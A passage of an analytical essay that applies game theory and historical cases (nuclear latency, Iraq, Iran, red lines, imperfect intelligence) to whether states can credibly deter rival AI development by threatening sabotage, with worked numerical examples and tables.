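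Protection covers active defenses, concealment, hardening and redundancy. It doesn't depend on the rival believing a promise, because the measures are already in place when the rival decides whether to attack. But the builder has to commit resources in advance and accept slower progress, and the rival can attack whatever is left exposed. Mueller adds that denial works badly against low-cost attacks. If an attempt costs the rival only 1, it will make the attempt at any chance of success above 1.25%. He also counts strikes on the rival's means of attack as denial, and warns that between the United States and China they could set off a major war.

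Retaliation may cost the builder less than protecting everything, but threatening to retaliate in kind may not be enough to deter an attack. A state that is losing the race might accept the loss of its own AI industry to cripple the leader's, so the leader has to threaten something the loser values more. The leader also has to know whom to punish. If retaliation would do 100 in damage but the builder has only a 20% chance of identifying the attacker, the threat adds 20 to k, raising it to 50, still short of the 56 required. Mueller thinks no state could bomb American data centers anonymously, but covert tampering could go unattributed. He expects that attacks small enough to conceal would achieve less, which partly makes up for the difficulty of punishing them.

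A state can reassure its rivals by developing AI jointly with them, being more open, or even deliberately leaving its own AI infrastructure exposed. It is unclear how much reassurance China would need. Mueller points out that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States develop the technology first and then put its discoveries to better use. For a state with that plan, L is small, and sabotage would destroy the research it hoped to copy.

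A builder cannot do all of this at once, because exposing a project to reassure a rival undoes its protection. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to protect its AI industry by making it more resilient. MAIM, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, requires nearly the opposite, that every large AI project remain open to sabotage. Mueller considers many resilience measures harmless to other states because they don't add to the builder's power to attack. A rival that relies on sabotage for its security would not consider them harmless, and might prefer to strike before the builder finishes putting them in place.

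## What the attack costs the threatener, and whether the threat is believed

A builder can raise the cost of an attack, k, by threatening to retaliate. k also includes the weapons and intelligence the threatener uses up, and the risks that it starts a general war, loses allies, or finds that it attacked a program that never crossed the line. The table divides the example's cost of 30 among these parts, using invented figures.

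| Part of k | How it arises | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Aircraft, munitions, agents and software flaws used up | 5 |
| Retaliation | A 50% chance of losing 20 | 10 |
| General war | A 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 | 5 |
| Diplomatic cost | Angry allies, sanctions, a precedent for others | 8 |
| Innocent program | A 5% chance of losing 40 | 2 |

The choice of weapon changes nearly every row of the table. American cyber operations against North Korean missile tests failed to halt the program but avoided escalation, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Bombing is riskier, and Pape (2026) warned in *Escalation trap visible in Gulf conflict* that limited attacks meant to make an opponent back down can instead trigger retaliation that widens the war. Cyberattacks can also inflame a dispute, but *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber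 Stability* (2020) argues that their effect depends on the geopolitical conditions.

The threatener suffers the loss from hitting an innocent program only if the builder has stayed below the line. The prospect of that loss therefore protects a builder that stops without weakening the threat against one that crosses, as long as the threatener can tell the two apart.

An untraceable attack has a lower k, but doubtful attribution has less obvious effects when there are several possible culprits. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) shows that if one state becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts toward it and the others can attack more safely. It also shows that better detection can encourage attacks if the newly detected ones are hard to trace, because the victim hesitates to punish a suspect who may be innocent. In 1998, American investigators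 first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks that three teenagers had carried out.

### A small chance of nuclear war

In the example, the threatener would lose 5,000 in a general war, about 60 times what it would lose if the builder finished the technology. Raising the chance of such a war by a tenth of a percentage point therefore adds 5 to k. The threat is credible only if k is below 56.

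| Chance of general war | Its contribution to k | Total k | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 30 | Credible |
| 0.5% | 25 | 50 | Credible |
| 1% | 50 | 75 | Empty |
| 2% | 100 | 125 | Empty |

The threat becomes empty when the chance of nuclear war reaches a little over 0.6%. No government can estimate that chance so precisely, so two reasonable advisers could disagree about whether to carry out the same threat. One RAND essay denies that MAIM's threat is credible, and when the builder has nuclear weapons, that dispute depends heavily on the chance of nuclear war.

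The chance of nuclear war also grows as fighting continues. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models conventional wars that can turn nuclear by accident. In the model, a state's investment in conventional forces affects both how long the war lasts and how likely the accident is. If each week of fighting carried a 0.1% chance of nuclear war, a one-week raid would leave k at 30, but a ten-week campaign would raise it to about 75 even if the threatener's other losses stayed the same.

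In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the political scientist Dan Reiter (2025) argues that strategists have greatly exaggerated this danger. He argues that wars almost never start inadvertently, especially since 1945, and that even the Cuban Missile Crisis was much less dangerous than most people believe. If he is right, k is lower and threats of sabotage are more credible than they seem. But the record does not rule out a 1% risk of nuclear war per crisis. At that risk, there would still be a 60% chance of getting through 50 crises without a nuclear war. Reiter also attributes the record partly to leaders who take care to keep their options open, and bombing a nuclear power's most valued project would be less careful than most of the actions he studied.

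### How sure the builder has to be

The builder cannot look up the threatener's k. It has to estimate the probability, q, that it faces a threatener who would attack. If the builder crosses, it spends c and gains V, but with probability q it suffers an attack, which costs it pV on average in lost prize and d in other harm. Crossing is therefore worth

V − c − q(pV + d),

and the threat deters the builder when this is negative, which means when

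q > (V − c) / (pV + d).

With the example's values this is 85 / 90, so the builder must be more than 94% sure that the attack would come. The requirement is so high because the builder would gain 85 if the attack did not come and lose only 5 if it did.

| Change to the example | Builder's payoff if attacked | Minimum probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 94% |
| Attack more reliable, p = 0.9 | −25 | 77% |
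| Crossing more expensive, c = 40 | −30 | 67% |
| Attack more harmful, d = 100 | −85 | 50% |
| Prize larger, V = 120 | 1 | Certainty is not enough |

Suppose the builder thinks there is one chance in ten that the threatener puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% and would therefore hold back. Then q is 90%, and the builder crosses. If the threatener actually puts the risk at 0.1%, it attacks, and gets −54 while the builder gets −5. Both would have done better if the builder had known the threatener would attack, with the threatener getting −24 and the builder 0.

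### Staking a reputation

A threatener that would attack thus has reason to prove it. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, studied how a leader can do so when words alone are unconvincing. In the model, each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment during a crisis. A leader who backs down incurs "audience costs", a political penalty at home that grows as the public confrontation continues. Once the crisis has begun, the observable balance of forces and interests has no direct effect on which side backs down. The side whose domestic audience would impose the larger penalty is less likely to back down, and Fearon expected democracies to have this advantage.

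Later, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compared two kinds of signal. Leaders can tie their hands by creating audience costs, or sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilizing troops. In the model, leaders do not bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely.

In the sabotage game, a leader can make an empty threat credible by publicly staking their reputation on the red line. Suppose a resolute threatener has k = 30 and an irresolute one has k = 75. If the irresolute threatener's leader publicly stakes a reputation worth more than 19, both kinds would attack if the builder crossed the line, so the builder no longer needs to know which kind it faces.

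Spending money is less convincing here. Deterring the builder is worth 30 to the resolute threatener, which would otherwise attack, but 56 to the irresolute one, which would otherwise live with the finished technology. The irresolute threatener would therefore match any sum the resolute one would spend. Spending is better evidence of how much a threatener cares. A threatener that would lose only 40 from the finished technology would not attack at a cost of 30, and deterrence would be worth 28 to it. A resolute threatener could distinguish itself from this one by spending 29, though its net gain would be only 1.

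Many military preparations do both at once. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a state pays for mobilization whatever happens, and that mobilization also improves its chances in a war. He finds that bluffing is then possible. In the sabotage game, moving more bombers within range might raise p from 0.7 to 0.9. This would raise pL from 56 to 72, making an empty threat credible for a threatener with k at 60.

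Audience costs arise only if an audience sees the leader fail to carry out a threat, which may not happen in a dispute over a secret program. If the threatener delivers its warning privately, or if only its intelligence services know that the builder has crossed, its leader can do nothing without suffering politically. A public threat can also make it politically harder for the builder's leaders to stop. If the political damage from giving way to a public ultimatum makes stopping worth −6, and crossing under attack is worth −5, the builder crosses. Critics of audience cost theory add that voters may care more about the policy itself than about whether it matches what the leader said.

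Reiter goes further and argues that leaders avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war, and that they prefer to sink costs because this leaves them free to back out. Threateners may therefore favor the signal that does least, in the sabotage game, to dispel doubts about their k. States can also use costly signals to show restraint, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines this use for the United States and powerful AI. But a builder that doubts the threat needs proof that the threatener would carry it out.

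### Leaving something to chance

Schelling proposed another way to make an unbelievable threat believable. A state that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take steps that might lead to one by accident. His "threat that leaves something to chance" requires only that the state be willing to run that risk.

Suppose an irresolute threatener responds to a crossing with a military standoff that may end in general war unless one side gives way. Each state would lose 5,000 in a war, measured in its own units. Stopping the builder is worth 56 to the threatener, so it would accept a risk of war of up to about 1.1%. Crossing is worth 85 to the builder, so it would accept up to about 1.7%. A builder that understands this can cross and wait for the threatener to give way. If the technology were twice as dangerous to the threatener, with L at 160, the threatener would accept up to about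 2.3% and could outlast the builder.

Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, call such a crisis a "contest of nerves", in which more resolved states generally take greater risks and do better. They think this picture may be too simple, because states in nuclear crises also use limited force that changes the outcome as well as the risk. Sabotage is this kind of force, since it can destroy the project and raise the chance of war.

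That chance can help the threatener up to a point. Suppose the builder would also lose 5,000 in a general war, so that raising the probability of war from 0.1% to 0.5% adds 20 to both k and d. The threat is still credible with k at 50, and d doubles to 40, so the builder now has to be only 77% sure of an attack to be deterred. At 0.7%, though, k reaches 60 and the threat is no longer credible. A threatener would need extraordinary control over events to stay within these limits. Reiter finds that states have never deliberately created such risks to coerce an opponent, and that fear of accidental war has almost never made a state give in.

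### Why secret weapons make poor threats

Covert sabotage avoids much of this danger, but it is hard to threaten. A nuclear power can display its missiles because an enemy that knows about them still cannot reliably stop them. A cyberattack usually depends on a flaw the target has not found, and showing the flaw lets the target fix it. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) that such operations are "best used rather than threatened". They were writing about attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons, but their reasoning also applies to attacks on a laboratory or data center.

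Suppose a threatener would lose 5 by using a cyberweapon that has a 90% chance of stopping the program and does no other harm. A builder that knew this would stop, because crossing would be worth −5. But if the threatener proves its claim by showing how the weapon gets in, the builder closes the gap, and the chance of success might fall to 20%. Crossing is then worth 65. If the threatener stays silent, an unsuspecting builder also crosses, but the weapon keeps its 90% chance of success. The threatener's expected loss is then 13, compared with 69 after disclosure, so it keeps the secret and attacks. If the builder had been deterred, the threatener's expected loss would have been 24, because the builder might still have crossed in secret. This threatener therefore does better by attacking than by deterring.

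Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, consider a compromise in which the threatener announces that it has such a weapon without proving it, but the adversary is unlikely to believe the announcement. Disclosure can also weaken the capability it reveals. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability.

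States sometimes reveal their capabilities. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find this more likely in long peacetime competition when the capability can be duplicated and the adversary may be unable to counter it. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, adds that states may do so in a crisis, for example as a substitute for direct military action. It helps if a state can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective but apparently fed them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends such partial disclosure and notes that a weapon too secret to practice with may fail in use.

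*Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) suggests that a state with many cyberweapons could sacrifice one by privately telling the target about an unknown flaw in the target's systems. This would prove the state's skill and its willingness to give up something valuable, and the target could then back down without public embarrassment. But the disclosure might expose other weapons that rely on the same flaw, or the target might misread the message. The target would also learn that someone was inside its network and could tighten security everywhere. Aircraft and missiles are still easier to display, but they also have the highest k.

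### Steady harassment in place of war

A state that finds sabotage easier to carry out than to threaten may simply keep carrying it out. In *Hassling*, Schram (2021) argues that limited attacks that weaken a rising state can prevent a larger war. A rising state cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Hassling, his term for these limited attacks, slows the rise enough for the rival to tolerate it, and both states can gain by avoiding a full war. One of his cases is Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor, which combined an air strike with a cyberattack on Syria's air defenses. The others are American operations in Iraq from 1991 to 2003 and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. Both ended in full-scale invasions, so hassling at best postponed war there.

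Hassling may also affect how much the builder attempts. *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) presents a companion model in which the builder chooses the size of its investment. The threatener sees the investment and then accepts it, hassles or goes to war. The builder knows the threatener's general skill at hassling but not how willing the threatener is to hassle. It wants to invest as much as it can without provoking a war, and has to guess how much that is.

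In one of his examples, the two states divide a prize worth 1, and there is a 20% chance that the threatener is reluctant to hassle. A cautious investment keeps the peace with either kind of threatener, while a bold one provokes a reluctant threatener into war. The table shows the results before and after a publicly known improvement in the threatener's means of hassling.

| | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
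|---|---|---|
| Cautious investment | 0.625, worth 0.395 to the builder | 0.65, worth 0.17 |
| Bold investment | 0.675, worth 0.36 to the builder | 0.825, worth 0.24 |
| Builder's choice | Cautious | Bold |
| Chance of war | 0 | 20% |
| Threatener's expected payoff | 0.44 | 0.40 |

A willing threatener with better tools can undo much more of a cautious investment, so the builder has less to lose by gambling on a larger one. That threatener will also tolerate a much larger investment before it prefers war. The builder therefore invests more and accepts a one-in-five chance of war, and both states end up worse off than they were before the tools improved.

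Better hassling can also hurt the threatener without causing a war, by making the threatener more predictable. In another of Schram's examples, the improvement makes willing and reluctant threateners more alike, so the builder has less need to allow for the chance that it faces a reluctant one. The builder raises its investment from 0.625 to 0.7, and a willing threatener's payoff falls from 0.525 to 0.475. Schram proves that, in his model, these are the only two ways better hassling leaves the threatener worse off.

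Schram uses the model to explain why Saddam Hussein kept weapons inspectors out of Iraq before the 2003 invasion, although his weapons programs were limited. In 1998 the United States had responded to the same conduct with four days of bombing. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike, and that he worried more about inspectors exposing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran. A prisoner's account of his own motives is weak evidence, but prewar recordings and documents also show that Saddam and his advisers expected air strikes. Schram accepts that nobody can know whether Saddam would have let the inspectors in if the Americans had been worse at limited bombing.

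Schram also allows that hassling could deter a builder. If Israel could wreck its rivals' nuclear programs every time at almost no cost, they might see no point in starting one. But a determined rival might bear the losses or find countermeasures. Attacks that cost Israel so little would also give it little reason to spare a rival that had stopped building.

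## Where the line is drawn and how much time it leaves

A usable red line meets three requirements. First, both states must be able to recognize it, or the builder won't know where to stop. Second, crossing the line must look different from approaching it. Otherwise the threatener will either attack a builder that has stopped or keep excusing one that has not. Third, the line must come early enough in the work that the threatener can learn of a crossing and act before the builder finishes.

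### How builders get around a line

*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes crises as a game of "finding ways to advance without attacking". One state sets red lines, and its challenger looks for a gap in them and takes what it can by fait accompli. The first state must then accept the result or fight to reverse it. Challengers can exploit four kinds of weakness in a red line.

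| Weakness | What the builder can exploit | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Nothing sets the line apart from the points on either side of it | The limit is 1,000 centrifuges, and the builder installs 1,010 |
| Imprecise | The two states can read the line differently | The builder must not make "significant" progress |
| Unverifiable | The threatener cannot tell whether the builder has crossed | The line forbids warhead design, which needs only offices and computers |
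| Incomplete | The builder can reach the same goal by another route | The line limits uranium enrichment, and the builder makes plutonium |

Governments often draw such lines. Israel promised in the 1960s not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and in 1968 its ambassador in Washington took the view that a weapon nobody had tested or announced would not count. Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* describes an American envoy who warned Iran against coming "too close for comfort" without saying how close that was. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) pointed out that Washington, by singling out enrichment above 90 percent, gave the impression that it would tolerate work on warheads. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, attributes such gaps to a preference for tangible indicators, which can distract governments from what the other side is trying to achieve.

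Altman found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, such as an ambiguous stretch of border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. Land grabs are an imperfect guide to technology programs, but a program probably has more gray areas than a border does, because much of the work has civilian uses and takes place indoors.

Stating the line more clearly helps only with imprecision. In slides for the research company NSI (2018), Altman called clear declarations "no panacea" and often preferred tripwires. One example was the small Western garrison in West Berlin, which the Soviet Union could not have overrun without starting a larger fight. An inspector at an enrichment plant might serve as a similar tripwire, since a builder cannot expel an inspector gradually.

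### Slices too small to fight over

A challenger using salami tactics advances in steps so small that none seems worth a fight. Schelling illustrated this with a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank and puts its feet in. If nobody objects, it stands up, then wades, and before long the parent is calling to it not to swim out of sight. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a game-theoretic study of the practice, gives Indian and Pakistani efforts to change the status quo in Kashmir as one example.

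In the sabotage game, the threatener loses 80 if the technology is completed and 30 if it launches an attack, which works 70% of the time. Suppose the loss of 80 arrives in ten equal steps of 8, and an attack can prevent later steps but not reverse earlier ones. An attack reduces the expected loss from any single step by only 5.6, so a threatener that considers each step separately never attacks. For a threatener that counts all the remaining steps, an attack at the start would avert an expected loss of 56. After four steps it would still avert 33.6, but after five only 28, which is less than the 30 lost by attacking. The threat is therefore credible only until the builder takes its fifth step, and at every point before that, waiting for one more step seems to add little to the threatener's loss.

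Only a handful of states since 1918, including Germany in the 1930s, have repeatedly taken territory from the same neighbor in this way. But a technology program advances in small steps even when its managers are not trying to evade anything.

Schelling's remedy was to draw the line at a difference in kind. Enemies could settle on "no gas" more easily than "some gas", because any limited use would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom. The first nuclear test is such a line, but as the Chinese case showed, it comes too late.

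### The timing condition

For the threat to work, the breakout time from the line has to be longer than the time the threatener needs to respond:

breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to strike.

Suppose the builder needs 12 months to finish after crossing the line. The threatener's intelligence services have a 30% chance of noticing the crossing each month, so detection takes a little over three months on average. The threatener then needs two months to decide and one to prepare the strike. The whole response takes a little over six months on average, which leaves almost six months to spare before the builder finishes.

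If research speeds up and the builder works three times as fast, it finishes in four months. The threatener's spies, cabinet and air force take as long as before, so the same line no longer leaves them enough time to act.

Even a line that leaves enough time on average can leave too high a chance that the threatener won't notice the crossing in time. With the payoffs used so far, the builder is deterred only if it is more than 94% sure of an attack. The table assumes that the threatener always attacks if it notices in time.

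| Breakout time | Time left for detection | Chance of noticing in time | Builder's payoff from crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months | 96% | −1.4 |
| 11 months | 8 months | 94.2% | 0.2 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 66% | 26 |
| 4 months | 1 month | 30% | 58 |

Losing one month out of 12 is enough to make crossing worthwhile.

The threatener can respond to faster progress by drawing the line earlier in development. To keep 12 months before completion when the builder works three times as fast, it has to draw the line where 36 months of work would have remained at the old pace. But a builder that crosses so early may never finish. If only half of such builders would complete the technology, the threatener's expected loss from letting one pass is 40 instead of 80. An attack would then avert 28 of that loss but bring the threatener a loss of 30, so the threat is not credible. When progress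 is fast, there may be no point that is early enough to leave time and late enough to justify an attack.

A builder can also avoid the race by working at a hidden site. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy judged that inspectors could report an open Iranian breakout within days, but that a covert "sneakout" through hidden plants was more likely. A long breakout time at the known site does not help a threatener that is monitoring only that site.

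### Stopping just short

Even when a line deters a builder from crossing it, the builder has little reason to stop well short of it. Work below the line is supposed to be safe from sabotage, and each step closer shortens the time the builder would need to finish if it later decided to cross. The builder therefore tends to advance to the line and wait there. When the builder could make a nuclear weapon but has not, political scientists call this position nuclear latency.

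To be safe, the builder may have to stop some way short of the announced line. As the builder gets closer to the line, the threatener's estimate of the chance of an unseen crossing, r, goes up. In the example, once r exceeds 54%, the threatener attacks even if the builder has stopped.

Up to that point, getting closer can increase what the threatener would pay the builder to retreat. When r is 30%, the threatener expects to lose 24. If the builder offers to dismantle enough equipment to bring r down to 10%, the expected loss falls to 8, so the threatener would pay up to 16 for the retreat. If r were 50%, it would pay up to 32 for a retreat to 10%.

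*Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015) collects cases of states bargaining this way. Japan used the prospect of going nuclear in the 1960s when it sought the return of Okinawa from the United States, North Korea extracted concessions in the early 1990s, and Libya traded away its enrichment capacity for sanctions relief in 2003. As early as 1975, the CIA expected more states to exploit their "threshold positions".

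Volpe argues that a state has the most bargaining leverage before it gets as close as it can to the bomb. The more convincingly it threatens to build one, the harder it finds it to convince others that it will refrain in return for concessions. He places the "sweet spot" at the moment when a state first acquires the technology to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Beyond that point, the state has to accept more intrusive limits to make its promise believable, and a mature program is harder to reverse. In the example, suppose that a builder with r at 50% can no longer convince anyone that it would go below 30%. Its retreat is then worth 16, no more than it could have demanded from further back.

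### Watching an uncertain program

So far the threatener has known roughly how far along the builder is. Bas and Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), model a threatener that has to guess. The builder must master two stages, for example producing bomb material and then designing a weapon. In each period that it works, it masters the first stage with probability ε and, once it has done so, the second with probability λ, possibly in the same period. The threatener occasionally receives an accurate report of the builder's stage and otherwise hears nothing. Everyone learns at once if the builder finishes.

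Suppose that the threatener would attack if it knew the builder had reached the second stage. After i periods without news, the probability that the builder is there is

S / (1 + S), where S = ε(α + α² + … + αⁱ) and α = (1 − λ) / (1 − ε).

Silence is ambiguous evidence because the builder has had time to get through the first stage, but if it had, it might well have finished by now. The table uses one-year periods and sets ε at 30%.

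| Years without news | Second stage hard (λ = 10%) | Second stage easy (λ = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 18% |
| 2 | 47% | 27% |
| 5 | 77% | 38% |
| 10 | 94% | 42% |

If the second stage is hard, the threatener becomes nearly certain that the builder is stuck in it. If the second stage is easy, the threatener's estimate of the probability that the builder is in it never rises above 43%. Yet after one silent year, the program with the easy second stage has about a 21% chance of finishing in the next year, while the program with the hard one has only about an 8% chance after five silent years. A threatener that faces an easy last stage may therefore have to attack on much weaker suspicion.

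Without a deal, the threatener in the model attacks once it learns that the builder has reached the second stage, or once it has gone too long without news. The outcome depends on chance. The builder may finish earlier than expected, or a timely report that it is still in the first stage may end a crisis. The threatener may also attack on suspicion alone and discover afterwards that the builder was years from finishing. Bas and Coe find that a program's progress, and intelligence estimates of it, explain the character and outcome of most historical encounters of this kind.

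The threat of attack never makes this builder stop. The program costs the builder nothing, and the threatener responds to how far the program has progressed, not to whether work continues, so the builder gains nothing by pausing. A line based only on progress can establish when a threatener should attack without giving the builder a reason to hold back.

In the model, slowing a program or watching it more closely can also make proliferation more likely. A threatener that expects slower progress, or better information next year, puts off its attack, and the builder may finish in the meantime. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of the article, lists sabotage among the measures that can backfire.

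### When the two sides make a deal

A deal can stop the builder by rewarding it for not working on the weapon. In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe show that the two states can make such a deal only if they would otherwise end up in a costly conflict, because the reward has to come out of what both save by avoiding it. Deals are most likely early, when the program is rudimentary, or late, when the threatener believes the program is close to success, but not in between. An early deal relies on the threat of sanctions, while a late one relies on the stronger threat of immediate conflict but must also offer the builder more.

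A builder that expects a generous offer later will refuse a modest one now and keep working, which can prevent an early deal. This conflicts to some extent with Volpe's argument that bargaining power peaks early. Volpe emphasizes that late promises are hard to make believable, while Bas and Coe emphasize how much the threatener must concede for a late promise that the threat of immediate conflict can enforce. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how well the threatener can detect cheating.

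Whether the builder keeps the deal also depends on how quickly it could finish the weapon. Suppose that avoiding war saves the two states a combined 10 a year, that the weapon would gain the builder 25 a year, and that the threatener has a 50% chance of catching a year of cheating. The most the threatener can offer, and later take away, is 10. If the builder has a 20% chance of finishing in a year, the threatener finds out about the cheating 60% of the time, because success also reveals it. Cheating then has an expected loss of 6 and an expected gain of 5, so the builder keeps the deal. If the chance of finishing rises to 40%, the expected loss is 7 and the expected gain is 10, and only certain detection would remove the temptation to cheat.

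### Candidate lines for AI

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* finds no obvious threshold for attacking an AI program, because it predicts that AI far beyond human ability will emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. The three most plausible thresholds have different faults.

| Line | Can both states recognize it? | Is crossing distinct from approaching? | Does it leave time? |
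|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of training compute | Yes, if they count it the same way | Only by convention | Yes at first, but less each year |
| A benchmark score | Only if they share the test and the results | No | Unclear |
| Fully automated AI research | Only roughly | No | Perhaps not |

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest of these to specify. A limit on it is arbitrary, because nothing special happens to a model at the limit. It is also incomplete because, as MIRI points out, developers can make a model considerably more capable after training. Better algorithms also weaken the limit over time. If they halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a limit set at an eighth of what a dangerous model initially needs will permit that model after three years.

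Benchmarks come closer to measuring what the threatener fears, but the builder runs the tests and can hide the results or design a model to do badly on them. Developers also have trouble predicting how well their next model will do a given task, so a builder might cross the line by accident. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, a model can score very well on benchmarks and still be very far from dangerous enough to justify a red line. A line based on benchmarks might therefore trigger an attack on a harmless model, and a threatener that knows this will hesitate to enforce it.

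Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects that process to take months and to be visible enough for rivals to disrupt it. MIRI replies that the process might go too fast for anyone to identify and stop, and that the line is at the latest point where a threatener could possibly react. The line is also vulnerable to salami tactics, because AI takes over research gradually.

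A builder would not have to fully automate its research. Suppose that finishing the technology would take human researchers five years, and that AI can do 90% of the work in almost no time. The humans need six months for the rest. If AI can do 99%, they need 18 days. The threatener in the timing example needs a little over six months to respond, so a builder could finish before it could respond, without ever crossing the line.

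The calculation assumes that AI can speed up everything except the humans' share, but experiments also need computing time. If 30% of the five years is spent waiting for experiments to run on a fixed stock of chips, the project takes at least 18 months however capable its AI researchers are. The threatener would then have about 15 months to notice, provided the builder could not get more chips.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Chip factories and data centers take years to build and are hard to hide, so this line leaves more time. But it would also delay beneficial uses of AI, and a government would have to convince its rival that it would attack over a factory whose chips might never train a dangerous model.

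## Acting on uncertain intelligence

A threatener rarely knows for certain whether a builder has crossed the line. It relies on satellite pictures, intercepted messages and defectors' accounts, which may fail to reveal a crossing or may wrongly indicate one. The second error can lead the threatener to attack a builder that has not crossed the line.

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) analyzes a game that includes both errors. *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2023) extends the game so that the builder can jam the signal. In the basic game, the builder secretly crosses the line or stays below it. The threatener then receives an alarm or an all-clear, which is correct with probability α, the signal accuracy. Both states know α, which lies between one half (a coin toss) and 1. After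 seeing the signal, the threatener attacks or holds back, and an attack on a builder that has crossed always succeeds.

Payoffs run from 0 for a state's worst outcome to 1 for its best. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| What happens | Builder | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Builder stays below the line, no attack | w1 = 0.6 | 1 |
| Builder stays below the line, threatener attacks | r1 = 0.3 | r2 = 0.4 |
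| Builder crosses, no attack | 1 | 0 |
| Builder crosses, threatener attacks | 0 | w2 = 0.5 |

### The belief that justifies an attack

Let b be the threatener's estimate of the probability that the builder has crossed. Attacking yields bw2 + (1 − b)r2 on average, and holding back yields 1 − b. Attacking is therefore better when

b > (1 − r2) / (1 − r2 + w2).

Here 1 − r2 is what the threatener loses by sabotaging an innocent builder, and w2 is what it gains by sabotaging one that has crossed the line. In the example, the threatener must believe there is at least a 0.6 / 1.1, or about 55%, chance that the builder has crossed the line before sabotage is worthwhile.

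Even a good alarm may not raise the belief that far. If intelligence is 90% accurate and 5 builders in 100 cross, it will produce on average 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones. After an alarm, the threatener should put the chance of a crossing at only 32%, and so hold back.

### Why neither state can be predictable

If the builder were certain to stay below the line, every alarm would be false and the threatener would ignore them all. The builder could then cross safely. If the builder were certain to cross, the threatener would always attack, and the builder would do better by staying below the line. In equilibrium, therefore, both states use mixed strategies, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. These probabilities can represent whatever the other state can't predict, such as who will win an argument in the cabinet, so neither government has to randomize deliberately.

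With reasonably accurate intelligence, the threatener never attacks after an all-clear. The builder crosses just often enough for an alarm to leave the threatener indifferent between attacking and holding back. If x is the probability of crossing, the threatener's belief after an alarm is αx / [αx + (1 − α)(1 − x)]. Setting this equal to the required belief gives

x = (1 − α)(1 − r2) / [αw2 + (1 − α)(1 − r2)].

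The threatener in turn attacks after an alarm just often enough to leave the builder indifferent. If y is the probability of attack after an alarm, crossing yields 1 − αy and staying below the line yields w1 − (1 − α)y(w1 − r1). These are equal when

y = (1 − w1) / [α − (1 − α)(w1 − r1)].

The table shows the results for the example. The fifth column gives attacks on innocent builders as a share of all plays of the game.

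| Signal accuracy | Builder crosses | Attack after an alarm | Attack after an all-clear | Innocent builder attacked | Builder's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 57% | 100% | 7% | 23% | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 70% | 34% | 66% | 0 | 13% | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 12% | 46% | 0 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 99% | 1% | 41% | 0 | 0.4% | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Better intelligence makes the threatener less willing to act on an alarm. The builder knows that a crossing would probably be detected, so it seldom crosses, and an alarm is then more likely to be false. A builder that does cross is attacked slightly less often when intelligence is better, 41% of the time at 90% accuracy compared with 46% at 70% accuracy.

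Better intelligence makes mistaken attacks rarer only by making all attacks rarer. In the last three rows, the threatener attacks only when it puts the probability that the builder is guilty at exactly 55%, so 45% of its attacks hit innocent builders however accurate its intelligence is.

Each state's behavior depends on the other's payoffs, so making peace more valuable to the builder would reduce attacks without reducing crossings. If peace were worth 0.8 to the builder instead of 0.6, the builder would still cross 12% of the time at 90% accuracy, but the threatener would attack after only 24% of alarms, because a smaller threat would be enough to keep the builder indifferent. This result assumes that the threatener cannot commit in advance to a rule for responding to alarms.

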